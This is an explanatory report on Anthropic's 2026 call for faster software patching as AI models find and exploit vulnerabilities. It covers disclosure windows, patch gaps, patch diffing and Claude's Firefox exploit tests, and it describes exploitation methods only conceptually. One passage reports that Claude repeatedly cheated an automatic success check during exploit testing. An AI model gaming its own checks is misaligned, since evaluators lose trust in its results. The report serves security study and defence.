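# Anthropic's February 2026 warning that software must be patched faster because attackers will have the same AI

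## What happens between the discovery of a software flaw and its repair?

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse). Anthropic expected attackers to gain the same ability, and it urged the people who defend software to move quickly while they still had an advantage. Fixing flaws was slow well before AI had any part in it. The person who finds a flaw has to tell the people who can repair it, and the repair then has to reach every computer that runs the software.

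### Flaws and the means of using them

Software contains many mistakes, most of them harmless, such as a misaligned button. A *vulnerability* is a mistake that someone can use to make software do what its owner does not want. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) govern the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Under these rules, a mistake should count as a vulnerability only if it affects security, for example by giving an attacker access or making the software unavailable to its users.

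An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to cause harm. Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's update on its scheme to give defenders early access to the model, reports that Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in wolfSSL and built an exploit for it. wolfSSL is a cryptography library (a ready-made component that other programs build in) used by billions of devices. With the exploit, an attacker could forge the certificates used to verify a website's identity, and so put up a fake bank site that looked genuine.

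People who find a flaw often stop short of writing an exploit. They produce a *proof of concept*, a demonstration that the flaw exists, typically an input that makes the program crash. The number of flaws found therefore doesn't show how many ways there are to break in. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) used separate criteria for the two when testing AI models on the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. A proof of concept had to crash the old version and leave the repaired one running, while an exploit had to read a secret from a file that code running in that part of the browser should never be able to reach.

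A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no fix exists. An *N-day* is a publicly known vulnerability that the maintainers have fixed, but that is still present wherever nobody has installed the fix. A flaw usually starts as a zero-day and later becomes an N-day. Neither term strictly applies during the period in between, sometimes a long one, when the maintainers know about the flaw but have not yet repaired it.

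One way to find a software flaw is to read the code. Another is *fuzzing*, in which one program feeds another large amounts of random input and records what breaks it. Fuzzing is easy to run at enormous scale, but it finds a flaw only if some input reaches the faulty line in the state that triggers the failure. A flaw that needs a very particular sequence of events can therefore survive years of fuzzing. Language models can now read code for flaws too, and they speed up several of the later stages.

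### The private report

A person who has found a vulnerability can publish it, sell it, use it or keep quiet. Most of the security profession favours *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainers and publishes the details only after a fix exists or an agreed deadline has passed. The details are kept private at first because releasing them while users have no remedy helps attackers, and nobody else can do much with them. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* describes the practice at length. CERT/CC is a coordination centre that has handled such reports since 1988 and can act as go-between, for instance when a flaw affects many companies.

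The maintainers then have to *triage* the report, which means checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious before anyone starts on a fix. Anthropic also triages its findings before it contacts a project, with its staff or an outside security firm reproducing the problem, reassessing its severity and looking for an existing fix. Some maintainers prefer to receive the raw findings and do the checking themselves.

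Severity usually means a score from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In its current versions, a score from 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and anything from 9.0 up is "critical". The *Vulnerability Metrics* page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database warns that the score measures severity, not risk. It also says that when a software maker announces a flaw without giving any details, the database's staff assume the worst and enter a 10. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, adds that severity describes what happens to users if attackers discover a flaw, not how likely attackers are to discover it.

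A flaw due to be published normally receives a *CVE*, an identifier in the catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The wolfSSL flaw, for example, is CVE-2026-5194. The catalogue dates from 1999, and the MITRE corporation maintains it with US government sponsorship. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains how MITRE and a network of authorised organisations assign identifiers. Many of those organisations are software makers that number the flaws in their own products. The rules reserve identifiers for flaws that somebody has published or means to publish, so the catalogue always lags behind what finders know. It also misses some repairs, because maintainers sometimes fix a vulnerability without announcing it.

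Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's own, gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes it whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero (2019) says the team set this limit because Google's researchers had spent more than a decade letting makers decide when a flaw should become public, and many fixes took over six months and some never came. Makers responded to the deadline, and by July 2025 only 95 of the 2,131 reports subject to it had become public before users could get a patch.

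Ninety days became the industry convention. When a patch arrives early, finders usually wait before publishing the details so that users have time to install it. The wait was about 30 days at Project Zero until recently and is about 45 at Anthropic. Whether the convention can last is now in dispute. In November 2026 Project Zero announced that it would shorten its window in steps, and Anthropic shortened its own three days later in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

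### Fix time and patch gap

A *patch* is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. The delay after a report has two parts, before and after the patch is available, and different people control each.

*Fix time* runs from the report until a patch exists. A finder can help by writing a clear report or proposing a correction, but the maintainers decide what to work on, whether the correction is right, and whether it breaks something else. *Patch gap* runs from the day the patch becomes public until the affected systems have installed it. This period is mostly controlled by whoever runs the machines, such as a hospital's computer department, a bank, or the owner of a phone. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work the same way, with the vendor preparing the patch and a separate "deployer" applying it.

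The division is not clean in practice, because the maker's habits also affect the patch gap. Firefox downloads its own updates and needs only a restart to install them. But its code is public, and the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied sat in Mozilla's open repository for a median of 19 days before Mozilla shipped the release that contained them, a wait that users could not have shortened. Microsoft releases most Windows security patches once a month, on the second Tuesday. Its Autopatch service, which manages updates for organisations, then typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the machines in a fleet, and forces a restart only on day 11. That is relatively fast, since large organisations elsewhere often take weeks or months.

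"Patch faster" can therefore mean that maintainers should write fixes sooner or that everybody else should install them sooner. Speed at one step does little to make up for delay at the other. If a project produces a fix in two days and a hospital installs it after two months, the hospital has been exposed for two months. As Willis (2025) pointed out for Project Zero, the flaw remains until the update is on the device, so only the total time matters to the user.

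### What attackers learn from a patch

The two delays also differ in how much attackers know. During fix time, if all goes well, only the finder and the maintainers have the details. Attackers may have found the flaw on their own, and Project Zero has long argued that this happens often enough to justify a deadline. Once the patch is published, attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch itself.

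A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. If it adds a line that checks the length of a name before the program copies it into memory, anyone who compares the old code with the new can see that the old version doesn't check, and can try sending it a very long name. Security researchers call this *patch diffing*. With open-source software, it takes little more than reading the public record of changes. Project Zero regards a public source patch as usually equivalent to publishing the flaw, even when the maintainers haven't labeled it a security fix. Patch diffing is harder with a product like Windows, because an attacker has only the compiled program, which lacks the names and structure that make code readable, but specialists have done it for years.

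Exploits long took enough work to develop that users had some time to install patches. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 publicly known vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. AI models have since made the work much quicker, so users now have less time. Maintainers can't realistically keep their patches secret, because a patch protects nobody until it is on users' machines. Project Zero thinks vague announcements wouldn't help much either, because attackers will spend hours working out what a patch does, while most defenders can't spare the time and want to be told.

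### WannaCry

The best-known attack on a flaw that already had a patch happened in 2017. Microsoft released a security update for Windows on 14 March. On 12 May, 59 days later, ransomware named WannaCry spread through machines that lacked the update (ransomware locks a computer and demands payment to unlock it). It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service, and the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) estimates that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled.

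The health service's digital agency had sent out critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to patch. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so a patch was available. But the agency could not compel hospitals to act, and the Department of Health had no formal means of checking whether they had followed its advice. Hospitals had also neglected their firewalls, which would have kept WannaCry out of even unpatched machines if properly managed. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, written days after the attack, called updating a responsibility that customers share, but acknowledged that it can be "a formidable practical challenge" for many of them.

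WannaCry is good evidence of the harm a long patch gap can do, but not of how fast someone can turn a patch into an exploit, because its makers used an existing exploit that had been stolen from the US National Security Agency and leaked online. Security experts quoted by Fortune (2017) said that the agency told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft, a month before the leak. The agency had kept the flaw secret until then, and that period counts toward neither fix time nor patch gap, since both begin only after someone reports the flaw.

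### Why open-source code matters

Windows had a large company behind it, with more than 3,500 security engineers in 2017, but much other software does not. Programmers usually assemble much of a product from open-source components that handle tasks such as encryption, imaging and compression. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026), which draws on audits of commercial code, found open-source components in 98% of 947 codebases across 17 industries, according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck 2026 OSSRA Report*.

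These components are often maintained by a handful of volunteers. According to TechRadar, Anthropic gave this as one reason for starting its search with open source; another was that such code runs everywhere from company systems to critical infrastructure. Relying on volunteers can slow repairs, because the report of a serious flaw may go to someone who has a day job and no contract with any of the firms that depend on the code.

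The patch gap also grows longer, because a component's patch has to be built into other companies' products before it reaches their users. Willis calls the first part of this delay the "upstream patch gap", when the original maintainers have a fix ready but the companies that use the component in their own products have not yet adopted it. When the maintainers of a library like wolfSSL release a corrected version, a firm that put the old one into its routers has to notice, adopt the new code, test it and ship an update, which the router's owner then has to install. Meanwhile, anyone can read the corrected code.

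## What did Anthropic say in February 2026, and on what evidence?

Anthropic's announcement was about finding flaws, the first step in this chain, but its call for faster patching depends on the later steps too. The company never set out in one place its argument that people must patch software faster because attackers will have the same AI. The parts of the argument come from a research post, an interview, a product announcement and the write-up of an earlier experiment, and they don't fit together perfectly.

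### The February statements

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues published the research post on 5 February, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. They wrote it for the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests what its models can do in areas such as hacking. They wrote that models could now find high-severity vulnerabilities at scale, so it was time to move quickly and secure as much code as possible "while the window exists". They did not define the window or estimate how long it would stay open. They added that models might soon outpace even expert human researchers. They also said that 90-day disclosure windows "may not hold up" against the speed and volume at which models find flaws, but proposed no replacement.

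Anthropic had already expressed this urgency in October 2025. Its *Building AI for cyber defenders* used the phrase "inflection point" after Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat the company's best model from two months earlier at finding flaws in code.

Anthropic gave the story to Axios first. In Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, described "a race between defenders and attackers" and said the company wanted defenders to have the tools as soon as possible. He expected the models to get much better and thought they might become the main way of securing open-source software. The research post gives the race much less prominence and treats attackers mainly as people who might misuse Claude. Fortune (2026) spelled out the risk that attackers could find and use the same flaws before anyone fixed them, which might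 favour whoever acted fastest.

The clearest statement came on 20 February, when Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, a tool that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to approve. The company wrote that attackers would use AI to find weaknesses faster than ever, but that defenders who moved quickly could find "those same weaknesses", patch them and reduce the risk of an attack. It expected AI to scan a significant share of the world's code in the near future. The announcement was also an advertisement for a tool that business customers could use to act on the warning, although open-source maintainers could apply for free access.

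The post that launched Opus 4.6 does not mention the speed of patching, but in it Anthropic called it critical that defenders use models like Claude to "help level the playing field". That phrase suggests defenders are behind, which fits poorly with the idea of a window in which they are supposed to be ahead.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and risks of Opus 4.6, describes two campaigns the company had already disrupted. One was extortion by criminals who used AI models, and the other was espionage, partly automated with AI, that Anthropic thought a state had sponsored. The company worried that AI would let unskilled groups attack large numbers of poorly protected targets, or let states with few resources operate like the best hacking teams. Opus 4.6 failed many of the hardest tasks in testing, but Anthropic judged that its new abilities could help both attackers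 and defenders. The discussion of cyber risk contains no target for patching either.

Anthropic gave its plainest advice to patch promptly a few weeks before it announced the 500 flaws, when it described tests in which Claude models attacked simulated networks of dozens of computers with ordinary open-source tools. It said the results highlighted "the importance of security fundamentals like promptly patching known vulnerabilities", words that The Hacker News quoted alongside the February findings. One network contained the flaw behind the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had left it unpatched for months after it became public. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the flaw at once and wrote code to exploit it without looking it up, according to the passage Schneier (2026) quotes in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*.

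Anthropic inferred from this that the time between a flaw's disclosure and an attack could shrink from months to hours. The experiment was modest evidence for that, since the model succeeded in two of five attempts, on a network that nobody was defending. In the wider test, it could not make meaningful progress on five of the nine networks without a specialised toolkit.

So the advice about patching came from a test on N-days, while the 500 flaws were zero-days, which had no patch to install yet. The 5 February post discusses writing patches but not installing them, and it sets no target for how quickly anyone should do either.

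### The statements as one argument

Put together, the statements amount to something like this:

1. AI models can find serious flaws in large numbers, even in well-tested software.
2. Attackers will have the same ability.
3. Defenders have an advantage for now, but it will not last.
4. A flaw remains usable until maintainers write a patch and the owners of affected systems install it, and both steps take too long.
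5. The convention of keeping a reported flaw private for up to 90 days may not survive the speed and volume of AI discoveries.
6. Defenders who move quickly can find and remove flaws before attackers use them.

Conclusion: defenders should find flaws, write patches and install them faster than they do now, and should start while they still have the advantage.

Almost all the evidence that Anthropic published in February is about whether models can find serious flaws, with much less on whether repairs are too slow. Its remarks about fix time were a mention of small teams of volunteers on 5 February and a complaint on 20 February about too many vulnerabilities, too few people and growing backlogs. Only the older sentence about known vulnerabilities addresses the patch gap.

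The conclusion would hold even if the 90-day convention turned out to be fine. Ninety days of secrecy may be too long if other people will soon find the same flaw, but too short for maintainers to write the fixes if they receive hundreds of reports at once. Carlini and colleagues did not say which problem they had in mind.

The claim that quick defenders can get ahead assumes, in the words "those same weaknesses", that attackers and defenders will find the same flaws. If similar models searching the same code do find roughly the same flaws, each patch removes one that attackers could have used. But a large program may contain so many flaws that two searches seldom find the same one, and then defenders could patch everything they find and still leave attackers with plenty. Nothing published in February measured how much the two sides' findings overlap.

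### How Claude found the 500 flaws

Carlini and colleagues ran Claude in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the one that hosts it, and gave it the latest versions of open-source projects. Claude had standard utilities, Python, and common tools for finding bugs, such as debuggers and fuzzers. The researchers did not explain how to use the tools or build a *harness*, surrounding software that would have given the model specialised knowledge about finding flaws, because they wanted to test what Claude could do without customisation.

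Attackers could get the same model and tools, because Anthropic released the model to the public and anybody can download the tools. If the result had depended on months of private engineering, an attacker with the same model would still have lacked something important. Anthropic's staff did still have to sort and check the results.

The search concentrated on *memory corruption* flaws, which make a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch. An attacker can sometimes use them to take control of the program. The researchers chose this class because it is relatively easy to check. Memory errors often crash the program, and a tool called an address sanitizer can catch many that don't. A *logic flaw* is harder to check because the program keeps running normally while doing something its designers never meant to allow, such as showing one customer another customer's records.

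Checking was important because maintainers were already receiving many AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. After the crash tests, Claude criticised its own findings, removed duplicates and ranked what remained, since many crashes are not serious security problems. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed each flaw in the first batch and wrote the patches by hand. As the numbers grew, the company hired outside researchers to help. Anthropic aimed to minimise false reports, even if that meant sending real ones more slowly.

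Carlini and colleagues described three of the flaws, all of which the maintainers had fixed by then.

The first was in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. Claude tried fuzzing it and then reading the code, but neither worked. It then searched the project's public record of changes and found an old security fix. It looked for other places where the program called the same function, found one that lacked that fix, and made a file that crashed the program there. This resembles patch diffing, in which attackers study a patch to find the flaw it fixed, but here the old patch led to a new flaw.

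Fuzzing and a first reading also failed on OpenSC, which handles smart card data. Claude then searched for functions that often cause trouble and found a place where the code joined several pieces of text with a function that doesn't check whether the result fits in the space reserved for it. Text that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, an error called a buffer overflow. Existing fuzzers had seldom tested that line because the program reaches it only when many conditions hold at once.

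The flaw in CGIF, a library for GIF images, is the most impressive of the three because finding it required an understanding of LZW, the compression method that GIF files use. LZW builds a table of patterns in the data and replaces repeats with short codes. CGIF's programmers had assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original, which is nearly always true. Claude found that the table has a fixed size and that LZW inserts an extra code to clear it when it fills up. An image that fills the table can therefore become larger when compressed and overflow the memory set aside for it. Claude also built an image that caused this overflow. Even fuzzing that ran every line of the library could have missed the flaw.

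### Gaps in the evidence

The three cases are good evidence that Opus 4.6 could find flaws that years of fuzzing had missed. They are weaker evidence of how often it did so, because Carlini and colleagues chose them as illustrations. Their post doesn't list all the flaws, because most still needed a patch, and it doesn't list the projects that Claude searched. Anthropic (2026) has since published details of many findings on a public dashboard, but the totals combine findings from several Claude models and don't separate out the 500 from February.

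The post also doesn't give the number of failed attempts or the cost. These figures aren't needed to show that a model can find such flaws, but they matter for judging whether it can do so "at scale" and who else could afford to. Any criminal group could repeat the exercise if finding 500 flaws cost a few thousand dollars of computing, but few could if it cost millions and required a large staff to sort the results.

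The "high-severity" claim is also hard to assess, because Carlini and colleagues did not say which scale they used or who set the final rating. The people who confirmed that each flaw was real were Anthropic's own staff and contractors, and the company was still working through triage with maintainers on 20 February. Later results suggest that models are less reliable at rating severity than at identifying real flaws. In May, Anthropic reported that outside firms and its own staff had reviewed 1,752 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved the rating. Those ratings were a different model's unchecked estimates, so the figure doesn't carry over to the 500.

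On 5 February, Anthropic said that some of the flaws had gone undetected for decades. On 20 February, it wrote of more than 500 "bugs that had gone undetected for decades", which implied that all of them had.

The same announcement promised customers a tool that would catch complex problems such as flaws in business logic and broken access control. The 500 flaws are weak evidence for that claim, because the search that found them had concentrated on memory corruption. Logic flaws are harder to find than most because they seldom cause a failure that an automatic tool can detect. They were still a research problem in December, when Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for them.

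Most importantly, the February work did not measure how long maintainers took to write patches or how long users took to install them, even though the warning was about speed. Nor did it test whether attackers could turn the 500 flaws into exploits. A file that crashes Ghostscript is a proof of concept, and turning that into a working attack can take much more work.

### Firefox, and the difference between finding and exploiting

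Anthropic tested that distance in March, on Mozilla's Firefox browser. It chose Firefox because the code is complex and among the best-tested of any open-source project, which made it a harder target than the software Anthropic had searched before. The team first asked Opus 4.6 to reproduce old, published Firefox flaws, and it reproduced a high percentage of them. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so the team then asked it to look for new ones.

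According to Anthropic, Claude took twenty minutes to report its first flaw, which was in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. The browser kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, which can let an attacker fill that memory with their own data. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the flaw one after another and filed a report with a proposed patch. By then, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

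Mozilla's staff then asked Anthropic to send all the crashes in bulk, without checking each one first. In two weeks Claude scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. They included 22 vulnerabilities, more than Mozilla had received from all sources in any month of 2025. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in Firefox that year.

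These results are better evidence than the 500 flaws because Mozilla, the software's maker, determined which reports were security flaws. Mozilla said it had fixed more than 100 bugs that Claude found, 22 of them security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). So nearly all of the 112 reports described something worth fixing, but only about a fifth described a vulnerability. Axios counted the 112 reports among the 500 flaws, which can't be quite right if most of them were not vulnerabilities.

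Anthropic next gave Claude the flaws it had reported and asked it to write exploits. To succeed, Claude had to read and write a file on the target machine, as a real attacker might. Claude produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both were crude, and Firefox would have stopped them in normal use. They worked only in a test version without some of the browser's defences, most importantly the *sandbox*, which confines the damage when an attacker takes over part of the browser.

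Opus 4.6 was nevertheless the first model that Anthropic had seen write a browser exploit with so little help. In *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (2026), Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues reported that five other Claude models failed the same test. They ran the test about 350 times, varying the hints about where in the code to look, and had to tighten the automatic check repeatedly because Claude kept finding ways to cheat it. They called the result an early warning sign and thought it a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because an attacker working with the model could do better than the model alone.

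This work makes the meaning of the February "window" clearer. Defenders could have an advantage because they have better models than attackers, or because the models are better at defensive work than at attacks. The first reason can't have applied to Opus 4.6, since Anthropic put it on general sale on the day of the warning. In March, Anthropic relied on the second, writing that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them and adding, "This gives defenders the advantage." A defender who finds a flaw can report it and get it fixed, but an attacker still has to build an exploit for it.

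That advantage was limited, because it did little against skilled attackers who could use Claude to find a flaw and then write the exploit themselves. Anthropic also thought the gap was unlikely to last very long, and urged developers to use the time. It was soon proved right by Mythos Preview, which followed in April and built working exploits for 8 of the 18 Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues tested. Defenders then had to rely on the other source of advantage, having a better model than attackers, which Anthropic tried to preserve by restricting Mythos Preview to its partners in Project Glasswing.

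### Safeguards against misuse

Anthropic can try to detect attackers who use its model. Alongside Opus 4.6, it introduced *probes*, which detect signs of particular harms by measuring activity inside the model while it writes a response. Anthropic had built six new probes for cybersecurity. It also widened the range of actions it might take against misuse, and said it might begin real-time blocking of traffic it judged malicious.

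Honest researchers and attackers often make the same requests, such as asking a model to find a memory error in a widely used library and write an input that triggers it. Carlini and colleagues admitted that blocking would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work", and promised to work on the problem with security researchers. They did not estimate how much legitimate work it would stop. Blocking conflicts with the rest of the warning because it obstructs some of the people Anthropic was urging to hurry. By May, the company had begun a verification programme that let security professionals use its models without some of the restrictions.

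Such safeguards can delay attackers, but only those who use Anthropic's models. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that many companies would soon develop models as capable as Mythos Preview, and that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse that could cause severe harm.

### How the advice became explicit

Anthropic's February advice to "move quickly" could mean many things, including buying its new tool, but the advice became more specific once Mythos Preview existed. According to a summary by daily.dev, guidance from the company's security teams, tied to Project Glasswing, recommended closing patch gaps faster. It suggested using two public resources to decide what to patch first: the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and a scoring system that predicts which ones they will use next. It also advised organisations to prepare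 for about ten times as many vulnerability reports.

On 22 May Anthropic gave separate advice to software developers and network operators, the two groups who control patching delays. It said developers should shorten their patch cycles, release security fixes as soon as possible, make updates easy to install, and be more persistent with users who keep running versions with known flaws. Network operators should spend less time testing and deploying patches. Anthropic conceded that none of this was new. It also recommended measures that work even when a patch arrives late, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and thorough logs.

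Anthropic's reason for the advice had also changed. In February it reported that AI could find flaws. By May it thought that finding them was no longer the main obstacle, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. The February argument had lacked support for its claim that repairs are slow, and the company's own difficulty in getting thousands of findings fixed provided it.

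On 8 June, Xiao and colleagues argued that monthly releases and rollouts over several weeks were too slow now that AI could turn patches into exploits, and that defenders should deploy patches faster. But they noted that industrial control systems and medical devices often can't be patched quickly, because they have fixed maintenance periods or must not stop running. As a more lasting remedy, they suggested reducing the number of flaws in software, for example by rewriting critical components in programming languages that prevent most memory errors. Neither the May nor the June advice included a specific number of days for deploying patches.

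By October, Anthropic was demonstrating attacks much more advanced than its earlier, crude Firefox exploits. *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), dated 27 October, describes five attacks that an unreleased research model put together. One let an attacker run code on a Linux machine without its user doing anything, and others worked against Chrome and Safari after a single click. The post includes a chapter on what such attacks mean for defenders.

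A week earlier, the company had published advice that put somewhat less emphasis on patching. In *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, Rohlf (2026) argued that finding and fixing flaws one at a time "scales poorly", because fixing even a critical flaw reveals nothing about those that remain. He proposed using AI to work out which parts of a program an outsider can reach, and then removing or closing off whatever a particular installation doesn't need. Attackers would then find it harder to reach flaws in the closed-off code, even if nobody had found or patched them.

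## How did security researchers and commentators react?

Most of the experienced vulnerability researchers who commented publicly believed that Claude had found many serious flaws. Fewer accepted Anthropic's view that defenders were in a race with attackers and could win it by acting quickly, and some who praised the findings ignored that view. The harshest doubts came from pseudonymous commenters on programmers' forums, who asked good questions but had little evidence of their own.

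### Researchers who believed the findings

Many users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, dismissed the announcement as an advertisement. Thomas Ptacek, who found and exploited vulnerabilities for a living for 15 years, defended it within days, replying that the vulnerability researchers he talked to "do not think this is a joke". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted the comment on 8 February.

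Ptacek thought that finding vulnerabilities might suit language models better than any other problem in software engineering. The work follows patterns, which models can learn from a huge public record of past flaws. A model can also try an input, see how the program responds and adjust, without waiting for a person. He saw no reason to suspect that Anthropic had faked its 500 findings, since AI companies have enough money to produce real ones. That last argument shows only that Anthropic could have produced real findings, not that it did.

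On 30 March Ptacek gave his reasons in an essay, *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026). Researchers tend to find vulnerabilities by following an outsider's data through a program until they reach code that mishandles it, rather than in obvious security features such as password storage. This can take obscure knowledge, and he recalled expert exploit developers who had learned how font libraries arrange their data in memory purely because it helped them break into browsers. He estimated that researchers had been spending 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on such puzzles. A model contains much of this detail, and every documented type of flaw, before anyone gives it a task. It doesn't get bored, and it can test whether it has succeeded because an exploit either works or doesn't.

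Ptacek isn't a neutral witness, because he had worked with Nicholas Carlini, the first-named author of Anthropic's post, and co-hosts a podcast that interviewed Carlini in March. In the Hacker News thread *Opus 4.6 uncovers 500 zero-day flaws in open-source code* (2026), he vouched for Carlini by pointing out that Carlini had written much of Microcorruption, a hacking game. But Ptacek also tried his ideas on veteran researchers, and reported that none disagreed about the direction of change. He said some were already running simple AI loops over software they had examined before, and finding serious flaws they had missed. He didn't name them, so readers can't check these accounts.

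Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and well-known security writer, was enthusiastic about how Claude finds vulnerabilities. "This is amazing," he wrote on 9 February in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2026). He quoted Anthropic's paragraph on how Claude reads code as a human researcher would, and told his readers that the details of each discovery were the interesting part. He left out the preceding paragraph, in which Anthropic urged people to move quickly "while the window exists", and did not comment on the race between defenders and attackers.

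### Three examples out of 500

The most common objection was that Anthropic had described only three flaws. On Hacker News, pseudonymous users asked for a full list with severity scores and suggested that the company might have picked its best cases. One said that five or ten fully documented examples, with the maintainers' responses, would have been more impressive than a big number. In Slashdot's *A New Era for Security?* (2026), one reader asked, "So what are the 500 CVEs?" and others wanted to know how many false reports people had thrown away to arrive at 500. People were quick to be suspicious because the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had just ended their bug bounty after a flood of worthless AI-written reports.

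These commenters had no inside knowledge, and some plainly hadn't read Anthropic's post, so their disbelief is weak evidence. Their questions were fair, though, and Joe Malcolm (2026) investigated one. On 20 February he wrote to oss-security, a mailing list about vulnerabilities in open-source software, that he had traced the fixes for the three published flaws and that none seemed to have a CVE. He wondered whether the maintainers disagreed with Anthropic about the flaws' importance, and whether the other flaws lacked CVEs too.

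A missing CVE is weak evidence that a flaw is minor, since not every repaired vulnerability gets one. More awkwardly for Anthropic, Malcolm also found that the CGIF fix was in a released version but the fixes for Ghostscript and OpenSC were not. Anthropic had described all three flaws as "now patched by maintainers", which was true of the public source code. But the latest official release of Ghostscript dated from September 2025, so users were still exposed unless someone had built the fix into their copy separately. Anthropic had explained the flaw publicly two weeks earlier, which opened a small patch gap.

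The most specific technical doubt was about OpenSC. A commenter called Max wrote under Schneier's post that the analysis seemed invalid, or at least didn't show how an attacker would exploit the flaw. Anthropic hadn't described a working attack. A reply to Malcolm on the oss-sec mailing list quoted the description of the OpenSC fix, which calls the risky function "a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs" and proposes removing it. That sounds more like routine cleanup than an emergency repair, although it doesn't settle whether anyone could have exploited the old code.

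Anthropic later published a record of a different OpenSC flaw, found by Claude Mythos Preview. *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* reports that Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer all rated the flaw low severity, and that nobody had yet reproduced it by running the program. It still has a CVE, so counting CVEs would not have shown the sceptics how many of the 500 were serious.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* is more helpful to the company. It describes an overflow with the same cause as February's CGIF example. The record credits Mythos Preview, so it may describe a second discovery of the same flaw or a closely related flaw. Claude assigned the "high" rating, and the spaces for ratings from a security firm and the maintainer are blank.

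Some commenters thought the targets were too easy. One said Ghostscript was so old and messy that any tool would find flaws in it, and another mocked the idea that searching for a notoriously unsafe function counted as advanced research. The second criticism is fair for OpenSC, where Claude did roughly that. A Slashdot user guessed that Anthropic had chosen neglected software to inflate its total.

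Carlini answered that charge, without mentioning it, in *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026), an episode of Security Cryptography Whatever, the podcast that Ptacek co-hosts. Most of the 500 flaws came from projects in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has been fuzzing important open-source software for years. Anthropic chose these projects so that nobody could dismiss them as untested. It gave Claude the fuzzer's task of finding an input that would trigger a memory error. The researchers ran this test about 20 times for each point where the fuzzers normally feed in data, and at some points Claude found a flaw in only two attempts.

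Carlini also gave the sceptics some support. OSS-Fuzz relies on small test programs that pass data to one part of a project, and some of the crashes Claude caused that way could never happen in the real software, sometimes because the mistake was in the test program. Anthropic's checks were supposed to remove such cases, but Carlini didn't say how many candidates they removed, so the Slashdot users' question about false reports remains unanswered for the 500.

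Another objection was that Claude had found only new examples of familiar mistakes. Carlini more or less agreed. He could follow every flaw once Claude had explained it, and he had seen nothing like AlphaGo's famous Go moves, which no human would have considered. He estimated that perhaps 90% of vulnerability research is matching code against known types of flaw. But an attacker doesn't need a new type of flaw, so the findings are little less dangerous for being familiar.

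### A company that sells the remedy

On the day of the announcement, one Hacker News user wrote, "Create the problem, sell the solution remains an undefeated business strategy." Fifteen days later, Anthropic launched Claude Code Security and cited the 500 flaws as proof of what its model could do. Logan Graham had already told Axios on 5 February that the company was considering new tools to bring the ability to more defenders.

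Investors sold shares in companies that might have to compete with the product. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, by Peter Dohr, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives the figures. JFrog, which sells tools for managing software components, fell nearly 25% on 20 February. The following Monday, CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler fell around 11%, and Fortinet and Okta roughly 6%. A cybersecurity exchange-traded fund reached its lowest level since November 2023.

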